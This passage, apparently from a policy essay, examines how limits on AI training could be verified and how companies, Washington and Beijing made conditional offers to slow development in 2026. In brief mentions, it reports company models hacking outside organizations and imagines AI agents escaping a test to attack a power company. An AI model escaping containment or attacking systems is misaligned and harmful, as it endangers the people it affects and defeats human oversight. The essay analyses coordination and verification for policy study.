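Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors would also examine one finished device in a thousand. That check would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if a saboteur had tampered with 1,000, but only about a 1 percent chance if the saboteur had tampered with ten. Ten chips are too few for a large training run, but a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

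### Are AI limits harder to verify than missiles?

Limits on AI are in some ways harder to verify than the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, when American aircrews could count the missiles on the decks of ships. Nobody can photograph a training run, and the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Deleting a model also may not eliminate it, as dismantling a missile does, because someone may have kept a copy.

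Chips, however, have some of the advantages that battleships had in 1922. They are expensive, only a few companies can make the best ones, and frontier training needs thousands of them. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, so the site needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100s. To find smaller ones, the agencies would need help from the host country's police and whistleblowers, and access to its tax records.

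A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could therefore evade satellite detection and break the 10²⁴ limit in twelve days. That would be a serious violation but would not give the cheater a decisive lead if much larger models already existed. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, giving informants and inspectors much longer to find it. Verification could be good enough even if it missed some small violations, as long as a dangerous project had to be large.

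Better algorithms could remove that protection. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and suggest interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could still pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed. Inspectors would also learn other secrets in the data centers and laboratories they visited, which Gan does not count among the drawbacks of monitoring. If algorithms kept improving anyway, home computers could eventually be enough to train dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try.

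## Offers between AI rivals in 2026: companies, Washington and Beijing

By early December 2026, no government had signed a treaty like the drafts above. But several AI companies had said they were willing to slow down, and the United States and China had begun to talk about the dangers of AI. Most of these offers depended on others acting too.

### What each company's pledge depends on

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, weakened a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

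That summer more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to back international efforts to slow the automation of AI research, but did not say how. Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, later endorsed the letter. Anthropic wanted "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible." OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of "coordinating to slow down future development as needed." Both statements describe joint action, so neither committed a company to slow down alone.

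Both companies had paused some training after their models hacked outside organizations, without waiting for anyone else. They largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps, which appear below with the February pledge.

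| Pledge or proposal | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators get employee-like access to Anthropic | Anthropic alone |
| Outside evaluators get the same access to OpenAI | OpenAI alone, which promised this after Anthropic did |
| Anthropic pauses if its safeguards are inadequate | A significant lead over its competitors |
| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Rival companies, and governments where the law is an obstacle |
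| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | Washington and Beijing, among others |

Only the proposal to embed evaluators in AI companies has drawn a matching promise so far. Anthropic committed to it without conditions, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said that his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The evaluators would check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow. These checks would not slow anyone down by themselves, but companies that agreed on a limit would need someone to check whether the others were keeping to it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better with "the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators."

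Support for the other steps is vaguer. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right," but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this doesn't endorse any particular policy. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did so could still use those capabilities to speed up its own research, the part of the race that worries Amodei most.

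Amodei's position also makes his offer suspect. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that kept every company in its current place would suit the leader. Hughes also spoke for the side that was building fastest in 1921, but he made his offer credible by naming the 15 unfinished ships he would scrap. An AI company could similarly name a training run that it would cancel if its rivals canceled theirs.

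Amodei turned to legislation in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for an AI law and lists what Anthropic has already done to follow them. He also describes a way for one company's example to spread without an agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but doubts the larger strategy. He believes that Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, and that its example therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence while copying precautions that won't be enough.

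### Why a pledge that needs everyone may never begin

Suppose six companies are at the frontier, and each promises to pause if the other five do. All six could pause, but they could also all carry on without breaking a promise, because each could truthfully say it was waiting for the rest. So somebody has to propose a date and check that everyone has stopped.

Even then, unanimity is hard to reach. If each of the other five companies has an independent 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 33 percent. The chance that at least four join is 74 percent. Requiring all of them to join also gives the last company a veto, which it can use to demand better terms.

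The companies could agree to start the pause with four of the five, but the fifth might then overtake them. A better rule would let the pause begin without any company too far behind to catch up during it, and would release the members if an outsider came close to catching up. Finke's proposed exit clause for governments works similarly.

A pledge to pause only while holding a significant lead also doesn't bind companies that are level, which is when each has the most reason to cut corners. If one company is ahead and pauses, its lead shrinks until the pledge no longer applies. Anthropic's change is still defensible, because a company that stops while it is behind may achieve little except to leave the frontier to less careful competitors.

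A law could solve the problem among American companies by requiring them all to slow down on the same day. It would not bind Chinese companies, which is the objection American officials raise most often.

### "We can't pause"

On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was about to lead the American side in AI talks with China, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump also rejected a pause, saying that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

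There is some evidence for Bessent's claim. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" and preserve American dominance. But the proposal included other terms. Amodei had said that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chip-making equipment. A government could reject that plan and still accept a pause that treated both countries equally.

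Chinese state television had set out two conditions for AI talks in late August or early September. The first was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition. The second was that Washington show that its rules bind American companies, which should face outside audits, before it asks China to restrict Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition already, because the administration kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. But the framework behind these decisions is secret, so Beijing cannot confirm how strict it is.

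Both conditions reflect the position of a country that is behind. A limit that freezes everyone in place hurts the leader less, and China has trouble telling whether Washington wants such a limit for safety or to stay ahead. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a special supplement to the Los Angeles Times and not the paper's own reporting, paraphrases Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying after the September summit that fairness between the two countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage." An American proposal to slow down together while tightening chip controls does not meet that standard.

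American officials fear losing a lead that they believe protects them. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind." If he is right about the chips, a short pause would be less dangerous than he suggested in September. But China may be much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips, because Chinese companies can buy some American chips and, according to Washington, copy the abilities of American models.

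### An incident channel before a limit

China's foreign ministry confirmed in May that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held a first round before Xi's September visit to Washington, while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails.

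During the visit they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents," according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House version refers to "super intelligence," the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence." Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked, said it respected the American wording, while the Chinese text kept the usual term. Each government could therefore publish the agreement in its own wording without the two having to agree on a term.

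A channel is easier to accept than a limit because neither side loses much if the other fails to use it. If China secretly broke a limit on training, the United States might lose its lead before it found out, whereas an unreported Chinese accident would leave the United States roughly where it was before the agreement. With a channel, neither government has to admit inspectors or stop building anything, and each decides what to reveal.

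A quick warning could still prevent a war. If an American company's AI agents escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for a deliberate American operation and retaliate. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July make such an accident easier to imagine.

The call would be embarrassing for the government that had the accident, however, because it would be admitting that it had lost control of a system. The call might also reveal what the system could do. Iraq's confessions in 1995 made inspectors more suspicious, and officials in Washington or Beijing might fear the same result. The two governments could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance which incidents require a call and promising not to treat a prompt warning as an admission of hostile intent. In September it was unclear what would count as an incident or what either side would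 have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against "illusions" about their differences. VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

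### What the Shenzhen meetings settled

Trump went to Shenzhen for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. On the 19th he met Xi alone and then held the first three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin.

| Subject | What officials announced | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Bessent said the presidents agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation | A written text, the meaning of "involved," and any way to check |
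| AI guardrails | Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" | What they would be, when they would start and how they would work |
| Nuclear weapons | The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation | Any cuts, and a date for talks |

The main source for the understanding on military AI is Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would extend that agreement to other military operations.

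The agreement also requires little of either side, since few generals want software to start a war on its own. A commander could comply by confirming every target, or by approving a whole operation and leaving each strike to a machine. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outsider watching a missile launch can't tell whether a person considered the decision or just pressed a button.

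Trump announced the joint guardrails on 20 November after returning to Washington. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls them a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. At the summit, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He may see the two positions as consistent, because two presidents can agree on a rule without giving an international body authority.

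The technology race continued around the summit. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centers. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes two rival groups of countries, one led by the US to secure AI supply chains and one led by China for AI governance. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition." Keeping the two subjects separate lets the governments agree on one without settling the other, as Gorbachev did when he separated the missile talks from SDI. But it also means China gets no relief from chip restrictions in return for agreeing to anything about safety.

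### The nuclear dispute over who cuts first

The same argument over what must come first has blocked nuclear limits. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but China says the United States and Russia must first make substantial cuts. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

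A freeze at those numbers would leave China with about an eighth of the American total, a far worse ratio than the one Japan's navy resented in 1922. An equal limit of 600 would make the United States scrap almost nine-tenths of its warheads while China gave up almost nothing. China also has more to fear from inspections, because an attacker that knew where its weapons were would have fewer to destroy than in the United States. American planners worry that if the United States and Russia cut deeply while China kept building, the United States could face two rivals with arsenals the size of its own.

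The two governments describe their conversations differently. According to the White House fact sheet on the September summit, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), Trump "advocated for trilateral arms control negotiations." China's list of outcomes leaves this out. The State Department said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Wang Yi discussed denuclearization when they spoke on 11 November, but China's account did not mention it.

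In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." Putin acknowledged that their peace declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. China was more willing to open communication channels than to accept limits, on nuclear weapons as well as AI.

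Cuts in stages could give Washington and Beijing each part of what they want. To use invented numbers, the United States and Russia might each go down to 4,000 warheads while China promised not to exceed 700. The two countries would cut again only after China had shown that it was keeping its promise. China would see the larger arsenals shrink first, and Washington would not have to make deep cuts while China's arsenal grew without limit. Russia would have to agree too.

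### Offers that would test each side's claim

Bessent's claim that China won't pause can be tested only with an offer that a willing China would accept. Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to join a fair pause. The chances of acceptance below are invented.

| American offer | Chance that a willing China accepts | Chance that an unwilling China accepts | Official's estimate, after a refusal, that China is willing |
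|---|---|---|---|
| A pause with tighter chip controls | 20% | 5% | 46% |
| An equal pause with no new chip controls | 80% | 10% | 18% |

If China refuses the first offer, the official learns almost nothing, because a willing government would probably refuse it too. A refusal of the second offer would be real evidence for Bessent's view.

A useful American offer would therefore be specific and short. No American company would start a training run above a stated size for ninety days, provided that no Chinese company did either. Both countries would begin on the same day, and Washington would add no chip restrictions during the trial. Outside evaluators would check records at the largest data centers in both countries, and either side could resume if it found a violation. If American companies lead by six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, they would still be ahead after ninety days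 even if China cheated the whole time, though faster progress since 2025 may have shortened the margin. Washington would also need the power to stop training, but so far it has mainly controlled releases.

China could test the American claim in return. In its post, Chinese state television suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. To turn this into a conditional offer, Beijing would have to name a capability, such as breaking into computer networks without human help, and agree with Washington on a test for it. Chinese companies would then hold back any model that failed, if American companies did the same. The agreement would have to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and a company can't recall after release. If Washington refused, Bessent would find it harder to say that Chinese unwillingness was the only obstacle.

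Either government would do better to raise its offer privately first. Trump has promised to win the race, and Chinese state media have called slowing down an American trick, so a public proposal could be hard for either leader to accept. Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing to a ninety-day trial would not prove that either side would accept a pause of several years, because a government can cooperate for three months while it waits for a better moment to race.
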